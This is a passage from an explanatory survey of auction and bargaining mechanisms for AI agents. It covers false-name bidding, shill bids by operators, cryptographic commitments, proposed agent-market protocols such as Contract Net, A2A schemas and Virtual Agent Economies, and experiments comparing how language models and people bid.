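But if the studio and the forecaster each bid $20 for one hour, the bids are the same as in the last section's two-hour example. They win with a combined $40 against the lab's $20 and pay nothing, although they value the hours at only $10 in total.

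The two bidders must trust each other to follow this plan. If the forecaster bids its true value of $5, the two still outbid the lab, $25 to $20, but the studio pays $15 for an hour worth $5 to it. A single agent can avoid this risk by bidding under two names, which economists call false-name bidding. If each hour is worth $5 to it, it can bid $20 under each name and gain $10.

Bidding under false names can still lose the agent money if it misjudges its rivals. If a fourth agent bids $8 for one hour, each false name pays $8, and the agent behind them loses $6. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives examples of both profitable attacks and ones that hurt the attacker.

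False names cannot help if the rivals' combined valuation is submodular, according to *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*. A valuation is submodular if an extra item never adds more value to a bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. The lab's valuation breaks this condition, since the first hour is worth nothing to it and the second adds $20. It is not enough for each rival to meet the condition separately.

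Designers can also build auctions for several items in which bidders never gain by using false names, but these auctions can lose much of the possible value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, the worst-case total value in such an auction is at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible, where m is the number of items. That limit is two-thirds for two items and about 18% for ten.

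A Vickrey auction for a single item does not have this problem. A bid under a second name can raise the price the agent pays but never lower it, because the agent must still pay at least the highest rival bid to win. In the VCG example, by contrast, each false name's bid lowers the price the other false name pays.

Bidding under false names used to take some effort, because a person needed a friend or a second account. Now an owner can easily copy a software agent, give each copy its own account and make the copies bid differently enough to look unrelated. Mechanisms that depend on counting bidders, or on giving each one a separate budget, are therefore only as reliable as the system that checks who owns each agent.

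### An auctioneer that invents bids

In a Vickrey auction, the operator sees the forecaster's $90 bid before setting the price. The operator can falsely claim that another bidder offered $89, and the forecaster then pays $24 more than the studio's true bid of $65. The forecaster sees only its own bid and the price, so it cannot detect the lie.

Sellers do use fake bids in practice. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) cites an estimate that 22% of listings in a sample of eBay Motors auctions contained bids from shills, who secretly work for the seller. Auction houses have also long announced fictitious bids, a practice known as "chandelier bidding".

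An auction is credible if the operator has no incentive to break the rules in a way that individual bidders cannot detect. Akbarpour and Li proved that a revenue-maximising auction cannot be sealed, strategy-proof and credible at once. Their proof assumes a single item, bidders whose private values are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the reserve price that maximises revenue. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises the result for three of the four formats. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), the Dutch auction is also credible.

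| Format | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| English (clock) | no | yes | yes |
| Dutch | no | no | yes |

The first-price and Dutch auctions are credible because the winner pays its own bid, so the operator cannot gain by inventing a lower one. The English auction's credibility is less obvious, because the operator could invent a bidder that stays in after the studio leaves at $65. But the operator does not know that the forecaster will stay until $90. If values can be anywhere up to $100, the forecaster's value is now equally likely to be anywhere between $65 and $100. Selling immediately brings in $65. Pushing the price to $75 gives a 71% chance of a sale and brings in about $54 on average, and pushing it to $85 brings in about $36 on average.

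If the studio had dropped out at $30, the operator could gain from a fake bidder, because pushing the price to $50 would earn it about $36 on average instead of $30. But when values range from $0 to $100, $50 is also the best reserve price, so an operator that has already set this reserve gains nothing from a fake bidder. If it knows the forecaster's value from earlier sales, however, it can profitably cheat in an English auction too.

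Credibility can also fail if the operator knows more than the bidders. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* finds that a seller with private information may gain by changing the timing or the reserve price during the auction, and that only the English auction then remains both credible and optimal.

The operator of a first-price auction can also profit by adding fake bidders if the number of bidders is public. With values between $0 and $100, the forecaster bids $60 against two rivals and $81 against nine, so seven fake bidders earn the operator another $21. Zeng recommends hiding the number of bidders. He proves that, among auctions that maximise revenue and never make a bidder worse off, essentially only the first-price auction with a hidden number of bidders removes both sellers' and buyers' reasons to use false names. If the number is public, a seller that wants to remove its own reason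 to use false names can do no better than a fixed price.

A fake bidder in a Dutch auction can only act by accepting the price, which ends the sale and leaves the operator with the hour it was trying to sell. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) distinguishes weak and strong protection against fake bidders, and the Dutch auction is the only revenue-maximising format with strong protection. In a revenue-maximising auction, strong protection implies credibility, and credibility implies weak protection.

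### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to switch to a first-price auction. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) reports that major advertising exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions because buyers wanted more transparency. In a first-price auction, however, every agent must again work out how far below its value to bid.

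Agents can keep the second-price rule by committing to their bids before anyone reveals them. Each agent encrypts its bid, sends it to the operator, and releases the key only after the operator has published all the encrypted bids. This stops the operator from adding a fake bid of $89 after seeing a bid of $90.

But the operator could prepare several boxes of its own, with bids of, say, $75, $85 and $95. When the forecaster's $90 turns out to be the highest real bid, the operator opens the $75 and $85 boxes, claims that the third bidder has disappeared, and charges $85 instead of $65. To prevent this, the rules can require a deposit with every box and give that deposit to the winner if the box stays closed. With a deposit of more than $20, the operator would lose money on this trick.

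*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* proves that an auction that uses cryptographic commitments can be truthful, revenue-maximising and credible in two rounds. The result does not contradict Akbarpour and Li, because it assumes that the operator cannot break the encryption. It also takes a second round, in which agents must be online to send their keys.

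Deposits do not deter cheating if extremely high values are too common. According to *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), the guarantee holds only if such values are no more common than under an exponential distribution. The paper also studies auctions in which agents can broadcast messages to everyone, which stops the operator from showing different bids to different agents. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) covers a wider range of values with an auction that may take more rounds, although their average number is limited. (Some proposed protocols for AI agents include commitments, as the next section describes.)

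Commitments stop the operator from inventing a bid late, but they do not keep bids private once the agents open their commitments. The operator and the rivals can then see that the forecaster would have paid $90. Cryptographic auctions can hide the losing bids, and even the winning one, by having the agents compute the result together from encrypted bids. This requires more computing and more messages, and an agent that drops out halfway can hold up the sale.

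Felix Brandt and Tuomas Sandholm studied how much of this privacy a protocol can provide without relying on a trusted third party or on encryption that a powerful enough computer could break. They proved that with three or more bidders, no such protocol can run a Vickrey auction without revealing more than the winner and the price. The result holds even if the protocol may reveal some of the losing bids.

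A first-price auction can meet this standard if the agents run it as a Dutch auction, in which silence reveals only that nobody has accepted yet. This is slow. If the price starts at $100 and falls one cent at a time to $60, the auction needs 4,001 announcements. Brandt and Sandholm proved that no faster protocol gives the same privacy.

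## How auctions and bargaining have been proposed for AI agents

The first well-known bidding scheme for computers did not guard against dishonest bids, because all the computers were working on the same problem. Researchers added payments and incentive rules once they began designing for agents with different owners. Recent proposals use auctions among language-model agents to share out computing power, pass unfinished work along a chain and settle deals between companies.

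### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked computers, called nodes, can share work. A node with a task to hand out announces it, other nodes bid, and the first node awards a contract to the bidders it finds most suitable.

His example is a network that maps vehicle traffic from scattered sensors. A node with plenty of processing power but no sensors needs signal data, so it broadcasts an announcement. The announcement gives the type of task, the node's position, the conditions a bidder must meet (it must have a sensor and be in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. The sensor nodes rank the announcements they receive by distance. Just before the nearest sender's deadline, a sensor node replies with its position and a list of its three sensors. The sender picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors,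 and its award tells this winner which two sensors to use.

Any node can play either role, and a winner can split its task and announce the parts. If a winner breaks down, the node that assigned the task announces it again, so no single failure stops the network.

Bids in the Contract Net contain no prices, and no payments are made. The manager, Smith's term for the node that announces a task, uses the bids to find nodes that can do the job well. Bidders have no reason to mislead it because they all help build the same map. Managers and bidders can still rank the options differently. Managers favor sensors spread over a wide area, while sensor nodes favor the closest manager, to avoid communication problems. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defines the whole field as cooperative, and the Contract Net in effect has one owner.

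Smith's protocol would be easy to abuse if the nodes had different owners. A manager that receives no bids can ask every node for an immediate answer, and a node can reply that it is busy, that it is ineligible or that it ranks the task low. A node whose owner wanted to save electricity could always reply that it was busy and lose nothing, because the protocol neither rewards work nor penalises false answers.

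### Voting with a tax

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, considered agents that have private goals and must agree on what to do together. They observed that if everyone's preferences were known, the best joint plan could be calculated. The purpose of negotiation is therefore to reveal preferences, and a vote in which honesty was each agent's best strategy would leave little to negotiate. Their agents belong to different owners, and Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996), in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, assume that once the rules are fixed, each builder can design its machine however it likes.

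The Clarke tax is the VCG payment applied to a vote. The agents put a value, positive or negative, on each possible outcome, and the highest total wins. An agent whose vote changed the result pays the margin by which another outcome would have won without that vote. In one of Ephrati and Rosenschein's examples, five agents vote on three outcomes, and the third wins with a total of 29. Without agent 2, the totals would have been 17, −22 and 5, so the first outcome would have beaten the third by 12, and agent 2 pays 12. Agent 4 pays 9 for the same reason. The other three pay nothing, because the third outcome would still have won if any one of them had not voted.

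One of several practical problems when software agents use the tax is how an agent should value an outcome that only partly meets its goal. Consider three agents that want different arrangements of coloured blocks. If each agent values only outcomes that fully achieve its goal, the group picks the third agent's favourite arrangement and that agent pays a tax of 3. If each agent instead values an outcome by how much work it would save the agent later, the group picks an arrangement that is one move away from everybody's goal, and nobody pays.

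The tax also must not go back to the voters. If the three cluster agents voted on who gets the hour and shared the forecaster's $65 tax equally, the studio would get $21.67. It could raise its share to $29.67 by bidding $89 instead of $65. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore divide the agents into separate voting groups and give each group's tax to agents outside it. An agent can work off its tax by doing tasks for others later, so the agents do not need a common currency.

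They left open how to stop coalitions from manipulating the vote and how to collect debts from an agent that keeps joining new groups to avoid paying. The later paper *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* names two more drawbacks. Agents cannot keep their preferences private, and one agent has to count all the votes.

### Buying a service: the ADEPT project

One application of ADEPT, a system for managing business processes, prepared quotes for customers who wanted BT (British Telecom) to design a network. Before quoting, BT pays an outside firm to vet the customer. Several firms compete for this job, so the agents represent organisations with conflicting interests. Vulkan and Jennings proposed an English auction for choosing the firm in *Efficient Mechanisms for the Supply of Services in Multi-Agent Environments*.

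The firms' offers differ in quality and speed as well as price, so BT's agent first publishes a formula that scores any combination. Each new offer must beat the last one's score by a fixed percentage, and the auction ends when a set number of seconds passes without an acceptable offer. A firm's dominant strategy is to keep improving its offer until any further improvement would lose it money. The firm that can offer BT the most wins, with an offer slightly better than the second-best firm could have made.

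Vulkan and Jennings also claim that BT's agent does best by publishing its true preferences, but this seems to be a mistake. Suppose a basic report is worth $50 to BT and a detailed one $80. Firm A can produce them for $20 and $30, and firm B for $20 and $60. If BT publishes its true values, firm B's best offer is the basic report at cost, which gives BT a gain of $30. Firm A matches that by selling the detailed report for $50. If BT claims that the detailed report is worth only $65 to it, firm B's best offer stays the same, but firm A has to cut its price to $35 to match it, so BT gains $45. To do this, BT needs some idea of the firms' costs, just as a seller needs some idea of the buyers' values to set a good reserve price.

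They preferred the English auction to the Vickrey auction because it adapts better to change. BT cannot legally pass on a customer's credit rating, so the service currently has a private value. If buyers could later resell such a service, the open bids would reveal useful information, as in the common-value auctions that Milgrom and Weber studied.

The second protocol in the paper covers a buyer (here BT) whose agent fails to start an auction and instead negotiates with the firms one by one. The firms then hold an auction among themselves. The winner makes BT a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and pays the others a small fee for staying out of the talks. This closely resembles a bidding ring. The firms are supposed to compete over how good an offer to make BT, but BT would have to trust that they do.

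ADEPT's agents negotiated by rules of thumb instead of using these auctions. Vulkan and Jennings left a comparison of the two approaches for later.

### Standard messages, and robots

Around the same time, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, was specifying message sequences that any builder could use. FIPA (2000) lists an English auction protocol, and FIPA also lists a Contract Net protocol. Both had the status "experimental" in August 2001. Vidal's *English Auction IP* explains that, unlike in a saleroom, the auctioneer explicitly accepts or rejects each bid, because a software agent must be told whether its bid has counted. When the bidding ends, the auctioneer usually opens a separate exchange with the winner to complete the sale. These standards suit agents with one owner or many, since they fix the order of the messages and leave each agent's builder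 to decide how it bids.

The purpose of a robot auction depends on who owns the robots. If a warehouse owns all its robots, each can bid the distance it would drive to a job, and the auction only divides the calculation among them, as in Koenig and colleagues' bundle auctions.

In a hypothetical example from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), robot A asks robot B to do a job near B and offers to pay for B's time and energy. B can only be in one place at a time, so it has to weigh the offer against the jobs it would give up. For a fee, B can ask agent C whether the price is fair and whether a better job is available. C has no body but gathers reports from many robots. A and B are bargaining, and C's information partly replaces the rival bids that would set the price in an auction.

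### Equal budgets: *Virtual Agent Economies*

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to trade with one another on a large scale whether or not anybody plans it. They propose rules for such a market but did not build one. They are especially worried about inequality. They cite research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so people with weaker assistants would repeatedly lose out.

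One proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who based a theory of fair shares on an auction. Each user's agent would receive the same amount of virtual currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, private datasets, priority in a queue and specialised tools, but not for other agents.

The outcome should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which means that no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. For example, two users have 100 credits each, and the pool contains four priority slots and four dataset passes. The first user mainly wants slots and the second mainly wants passes. At 25 credits per item, the first buys all the slots, the second buys all the passes, and neither would swap.

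Equal budgets do not guarantee this. If the first user's agent bids badly and pays 50 credits per slot, it gets only two slots. The second user's agent can then buy the other two slots and all four passes, and the first user would prefer that share. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively or make better use of what they win.

A bid in this currency shows how much a user wants one thing compared with the other things the currency could buy. The auction may therefore not give a resource to the user who would pay the most dollars for it. Economists use the term "price of fairness" for the loss in total value from insisting on a fair division, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be such a loss.

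As with any bidding credits, the currency must still be worth something after the auction. In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. The assistant that gives way receives virtual currency from the other, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. They also cite an early experiment in which paired agents bid with a self-contained currency. The results were good as long as the agents considered the future cost of spending.

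They name several other risks:

- People who have no agent, or do not want one, would have no say in how the market divides shared resources.
- One person could register many false identities and collect an allowance for each. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that an account belongs to a unique human being, for instance through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another.
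- Agents trade too fast for people to intervene. Researchers attribute the 2010 "flash crash" in the stock market to automated trading, and a similar collapse among AI agents could spread to the ordinary economy.

A separate currency would help contain a crash, but the agents' market would be useless without some connection to the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues want people to oversee the exchange between the two currencies. The exchange also affects fairness, because a user who can buy more of the virtual currency with dollars no longer has the same budget as everyone else.

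### Buying and reselling unfinished work

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a market in which language-model agents trade unfinished tasks. An agent buys a task, does one step of the work, and sells the result to the next agent. Its profit is the sale price minus the purchase price and the cost of running its model. The last agent collects the customer's reward. An agent early in the chain therefore earns more if its work makes the later steps more valuable, and no central planner has to decide who deserves credit.

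Researchers have compared three payment rules for auctions among AI agents. Under the second-price rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid, the seller receives the highest bid, and the platform pays the difference. Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the seller the second-highest bid. Under the first-price rule, the buyer pays the seller the highest bid.

Consider a customer who pays $1 for a translation. The last step costs the best agent one cent, so the unfinished job is worth $0.99 to it. What it pays, and what reaches the seller, depends on whether it has a rival:

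| Rival for the last step | Second-price | Credit-conserving Vickrey | First-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | buyer pays $0, seller gets $0.99 | both $0 | both close to $0 |
| One, with a value of $0.95 | buyer pays $0.95, seller gets $0.99 | both $0.95 | both just over $0.95 |
| An exact copy | both $0.99 | both $0.99 | both $0.99 |

Earlier theoretical work by Chang and colleagues assumed that every agent competes with an exact clone of itself. All the value then passes back along the chain, as in the last row, but the winner makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues argue that owners would not bother to join such a market, and that no owner would clone its agent just to compete away its own profit. They did not test this case.

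They did test the opposite extreme, in an artificial translation task with a single agent for each pair of languages. Translating French directly into English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. Under the second-price rule, the platform had to put in $0.88 at one step. Under the other two rules, the lone buyer paid almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their costs and dropped out. Their exit left other agents without rivals, and the market collapsed.

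When there were several agents for each language pair, with costs that varied by up to half in either direction, the market found the cheapest route from French to Korean, which runs through Spanish and English and costs $0.04, and the agents still made a profit. Gemp and colleagues call this imperfect competition. The result is encouraging for markets of similar agents but less so for specialists, because the only agent that can do a certain step is also the only buyer for the work that leads up to it.

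Under first-price rules, each agent also has to learn how far to bid below its value. A small neural network does this, while the language model that does the work stays unchanged. Gemp and colleagues tried four methods:

- **Mirror descent** lowers its bid, as a fraction of its estimated value, after a win and raises it after a loss.
- **Thompson sampling** draws a random guess at the lowest winning bid from its current beliefs. Even when those beliefs are centred on the right answer, it guesses too low and loses about half the time.
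- **The Bayes-optimal method** makes the bid with the highest expected profit under the same kind of beliefs. It tends to bid low, lose and take the loss as confirmation of what it already believed, so it stops learning.
- **PPO**, a general-purpose method of reinforcement learning, adjusts its bids according to profit. When competition grows, even a win brings less profit than before, which PPO treats as a reason to bid lower.

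Only mirror descent and PPO kept the market going with two agents for each pair of languages, but all the methods did with four. For the two Vickrey rules, the experimenters fixed every bid at the agent's estimated value, so the comparison does not show whether learning agents would bid truthfully under them.

Gemp and colleagues then used first-price auctions for two kinds of research question. In the News Market, agents with access to different collections of invented documents compete to add evidence, and a final agent writes the answer. In HotpotQA, each of ten agents holds one paragraph, and only two of the paragraphs are relevant. For comparison, single agents did all the steps themselves.

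| | News Market: correct | News Market: cost per task | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Single agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

All the market's agents ran on the small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the News Market, mirror descent brought them close to the large model's performance at a tenth of its cost. In HotpotQA, the market was no more accurate than one small agent working alone and cost eight times as much. Most of that cost came from an "assessor", a central model that rates, before the bidding starts, how useful each agent would be at the next step. The agents base their bids on these ratings, so the market is less decentralised than the paper's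 title suggests, as Gemp and colleagues acknowledge.

The third test used olympiad-level mathematics problems. After each attempt, an agent bidding to submit the answer competed against agents bidding to check or improve it, so the winning bid determined whether work stopped. The auction got 74.8% of the problems right, compared with 72.6% for a model instructed to decide when to stop and 71.8% for a method that always used two rounds of improvement. The auction used an average of 0.28 rounds of improvement per problem.

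The market is meant for agents with many owners, but here one team ran all the agents. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work. They contrast their design with a market by Liu and others, in which contractors compete to do a task for the lowest price and can subcontract parts of it. This resembles a Contract Net with prices added.

### Auction rules for the A2A protocol

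Google announced the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard in April 2025. It lets one company's agent find another's, give it a task and exchange messages about it, and more than 150 organisations have adopted it. Like the FIPA standards, it governs messages but does nothing to make deals efficient or bids honest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tried to add a layer that would do both.

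The rules are written as schemas, templates that a computer can check. The bargaining schema covers alternating offers. It allows three messages (an offer, an acceptance and a refusal that ends the talks) and sets a deadline that neither agent can move. The auction schema covers a sealed-bid Vickrey auction. Each bidder sends its bid with a cryptographic commitment and later reveals the key. Only the auctioneer may see a bid before the auction closes, and the price must follow the VCG rule.

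A program between the agents reads every message before passing it on. If a message breaks a rule, such as by disclosing a bid too early, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is allowed but looks like a mistake, the program delivers it with a note. It also records everything.

The commitment stops a bidder from changing its bid after the close, but it does not stop an auctioneer from inventing a bid. In this schema, the first message already contains the amount, so the auctioneer could read the forecaster's $90 bid and add a false $89 bid, and the resulting price would pass the check.

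Albayaydh and Zhao tested the schemas on two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as highly as B, and the other valued B twice as highly as A. The total value is highest, at 400, when each agent takes all of the good it prefers. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each model ran 30 trials in each of three settings. The table gives the average share of the maximum in the talks that ended in a deal, with the standard deviation in brackets.

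| | Free conversation | Schema only | Schema and checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% (10) | 76% (15) | 78% (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% (9) | 84% (7) | 83% (6) |

With the schema, every negotiation ended in a deal. In free conversation, the first model reached a deal in 27 of 30 negotiations and the second in 28 of 30. Albayaydh and Zhao read the first model's three recorded failures and found that two were deals their software had not recognised.

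The smaller model did little better than an even split under any of the rules, so the schema mostly helped the more capable model. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the checking program made the results less variable. The reduction is clear for the smaller model, but for Llama 4 Scout it is small enough to be due to chance. The program cannot detect manipulation by an agent whose messages all have the right form.

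In the auction task, three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and with each model the bidder with the highest value won all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in every trial. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a winning bid of exactly 90 in only one trial, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 89.

The Vickrey auction makes honest bidding the best policy, and one of the models did not follow that policy precisely. This is more accurate than Albayaydh and Zhao's conclusion that the guarantee of honest bidding depends on the model behind the agent. The mistakes did no harm here because the nearest rival's value was 65, and any bid from 75 to 100 beats that. If a rival had valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost. The perfect efficiency score is therefore weak evidence of how the smaller model would do in a closer contest. A company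 that changed the model behind its agent could also change how the agent bids, and A2A would not show it.

A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, failed. The agents reached an agreement in only 1 of 24 trials before the day's allowance of model calls ran out. The software also gave them the same instructions in settings that were meant to differ, so the task could not have compared those settings. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the model was also too small for three agents to accept exactly the same division within six rounds.

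### Where the Zeuthen strategy fits

Neither of the two 2026 systems uses the Zeuthen strategy. Gemp and colleagues use only auctions, and Albayaydh and Zhao based their bargaining rules on formulas that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 1998. These formulas set an agent's next offer according to the deadline and the other side's behaviour.

The Zeuthen strategy would be hard to use over A2A as it stands. An agent has to know what each deal is worth to the other side, but A2A is designed to keep agents from seeing each other's internal state. Albayaydh and Zhao's schema also treats repeated concessions as a sign of confusion and requires an agent that concedes twice in a row to give a reason. A Zeuthen player may have to make such consecutive concessions to reach a deal.

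## How language models bid and bargain in experiments

The guarantees in the earlier sections hold for agents that work out their best move and make it. A programmer can build such an agent for a Vickrey auction with a single instruction, to bid its owner's value. A language model's bid depends on how it interprets the rules, and the model may also be wrong about what its owner wants. Researchers have studied how much this matters by putting models into simulated auctions and negotiations and comparing their moves with the theory.

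### Sealed bids and a rising price

Zhu and colleagues ran second-price auctions in which all three bidders were language models. Each bidder's value was a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, all equally likely. In the sealed-bid version, each model sent one bid. In the clock version, the price rose from zero in steps of 50 cents, and at each price a model chose whether to stay or leave, without being told when its rivals left. Both prompts explained the rules and asked for a short plan before each move.

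The best strategy is the same in both versions: to bid one's value or to stay in until the price reaches it. The table shows how far the average bid or exit price was from the bidder's value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Every model bid too low on average. Gemma's sealed bids averaged more than a fifth below the mean value of $24.50. Some sealed bids were off by $10 to $20, but errors that large mostly disappeared in clock auctions.

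These models were released in 2024 or early 2025. Zhu and colleagues chose them because they can follow the task but still make enough mistakes to study, so the table gives little information about the best models of late 2026.

The bidders learned nothing about their rivals from the clock, so the improvement must come from how it presents the decision. This fits Li's theory, since the clock is obviously strategy-proof and the sealed bid is not. But the clock also makes each decision a plain yes or no with an immediate consequence. Zhu and colleagues cite Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's experiments with human bidders, in which seeing the clock and being told when rivals dropped out improved bidding, while bidding step by step brought no significant further improvement. Obvious strategy-proofness may therefore not be the whole explanation.

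The clock auction is also expensive to run with language models, because a bidder with a value of $40 may have to answer about 80 questions, each in a separate model call, instead of sending one bid.

### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed bid and changed only the text around it. One addition, the "payoff tree", explains that the model wins and pays the second-highest bid if its own bid is the highest, and otherwise pays nothing. Another states that the model's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Other prompts asked the model to guess what its rivals would do, to think about worst cases, or to adopt a particular attitude to risk. The table gives the average size of the error, counting bids above and below value alike.

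| Addition to the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $3.20 |
| Payoff tree | $1.29 |
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $1.95 |
| All bidders are rational, and all know it | $2.13 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.07 |
| What do the others think you will bid? | $3.87 |
| What will the others bid? | $3.93 |
| You dislike risk | $4.71 |

The prompts that explained the payment rule helped most. The payoff tree includes the sentence about winning and paying, so the experiment cannot show whether the tree itself adds anything.

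Guessing rivals' bids does not help a model in this auction, because its best bid is the same whatever they do. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to guess, all four bid further from their values. The models seem to have bid as if a good forecast could save money, as it could in a first-price auction.

The instruction about risk should have made no difference either, since bidding one's value is best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. The cautious version told the model that it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10, and the models' average bid dropped to $4.71 below value. With a risk-loving version, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above its value on average. An owner who tells an agent to be careful with money may therefore make it lose auctions it should have won.

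The evidence for individual prompts is weaker than it looks in the table. Zhu and colleagues tested twenty prompts, and after they corrected for testing that many, the gains from the payoff tree and the payment sentence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither these gains nor the harm from guessing at rivals and from disliking risk is significant in a stricter test that counts each model as one observation, though that test is hard to pass with only four models.

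### The plan and the bid

The models' mistakes were already in their short plans, which they mostly followed. Most plans named a dollar amount, and the models' bids differed from it by only 28 to 82 cents on average.

The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit. One GPT-4o bidder with a value of $34 bid $33.90. Bidding below value makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but not under second-price rules. The largest errors came from plans that did not start from the value or that took an arbitrary fraction of it. A Gemini bidder with a value of $17 decided that half was a good place to start and bid $8.50.

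GPT-4o hardly adjusted its bids to the payment rule. It bid 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. With three bidders and uniformly distributed values, the equilibrium bids are two-thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, respectively. GPT-4o therefore overbid in first-price auctions, underbid slightly in second-price auctions and underbid by a large margin in third-price auctions.

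Changes in the models' bids did not match changes in their explanations. After reading that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, the models bid more accurately, but none of their 600 plans repeated the point. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. An owner who checks an agent by reading its reasoning could therefore approve one that mentions the right considerations but bids badly.

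The clock auction did not depend on the model explaining the rule for leaving either. Claude 3.5 Haiku's exit prices were off by only 27 cents when its plan stated the rule and 43 cents when it did not.

### Stronger models

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeat the sealed-bid tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the rules, these models' bids differed from their values by 3 cents on average, which left no room for helpful prompts to improve them. Many of the models' plans contained a proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

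One change of wording still made some models bid much less accurately. Researchers who study how to explain auctions have suggested describing the second-price rule in terms of a "price to win", the highest bid placed by anyone else. A bidder who bids more than this price wins and pays it. This description is correct and arguably makes the incentive clearer, but it doesn't refer to the second-highest bid. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value under the standard description, missed by $8.70 on average under this one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made no errors.

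Claude Sonnet 5's plans show that it failed because it solved the wrong auction. In 145 of them, nearly all under this wording, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, in which each of three bidders should offer two-thirds of its value. At the average value of $24.50, that bid is about $8.20 too low, which accounts for most of the error.

Even in the clock auction, Claude Sonnet 5's exit prices were $2.12 from its value when the prompt described values as partly shared among the bidders, compared with 49 cents when the prompt described them as independent. Its own value was private in both cases, so the best exit price was the same.

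### The same auctions with people

People also misplay these auctions, and Shah and colleagues compared their mistakes with those of five models. Three researchers worked on both this study and the one on prompts, so the two are not independent. Shah and colleagues measure the average distance between the actual bids and the bids that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. With values from $0 to $49, the recommended second-price bid averages $24.50, so a score of 10% means that bids are off by about $2.45 on average.

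The human figures are estimates. Published experiments rarely include individual bids, so Shah and colleagues fitted a simple model to the averages reported in the original papers and simulated bids from it. They estimated people's error at 24.8% in first-price auctions with private values (plausible range 22.3% to 27.3%) and 5.6% in second-price auctions (4.5% to 6.8%).

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Llama-3-8B |
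|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% | 32.3% |

People, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all bid worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Theory suggests this, since bidding well in a first-price auction requires reasoning about rivals. Llama-3-8B, a small model, bid badly throughout, and did worse in the second-price auction, which has a dominant strategy.

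When people make mistakes in second-price auctions, they tend to bid too high, which raises the price the seller receives. Most of these models err by bidding too low, which lowers it. In the experiment that the human figure comes from, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below. Of the GPT-4o bids that missed by more than 2%, 81% were too low. In first-price auctions, people and the three larger non-reasoning models all tend to shade their bids too little and so bid above the equilibrium. This is expected for GPT-4o, given its habit of bidding a fixed fraction of its value.

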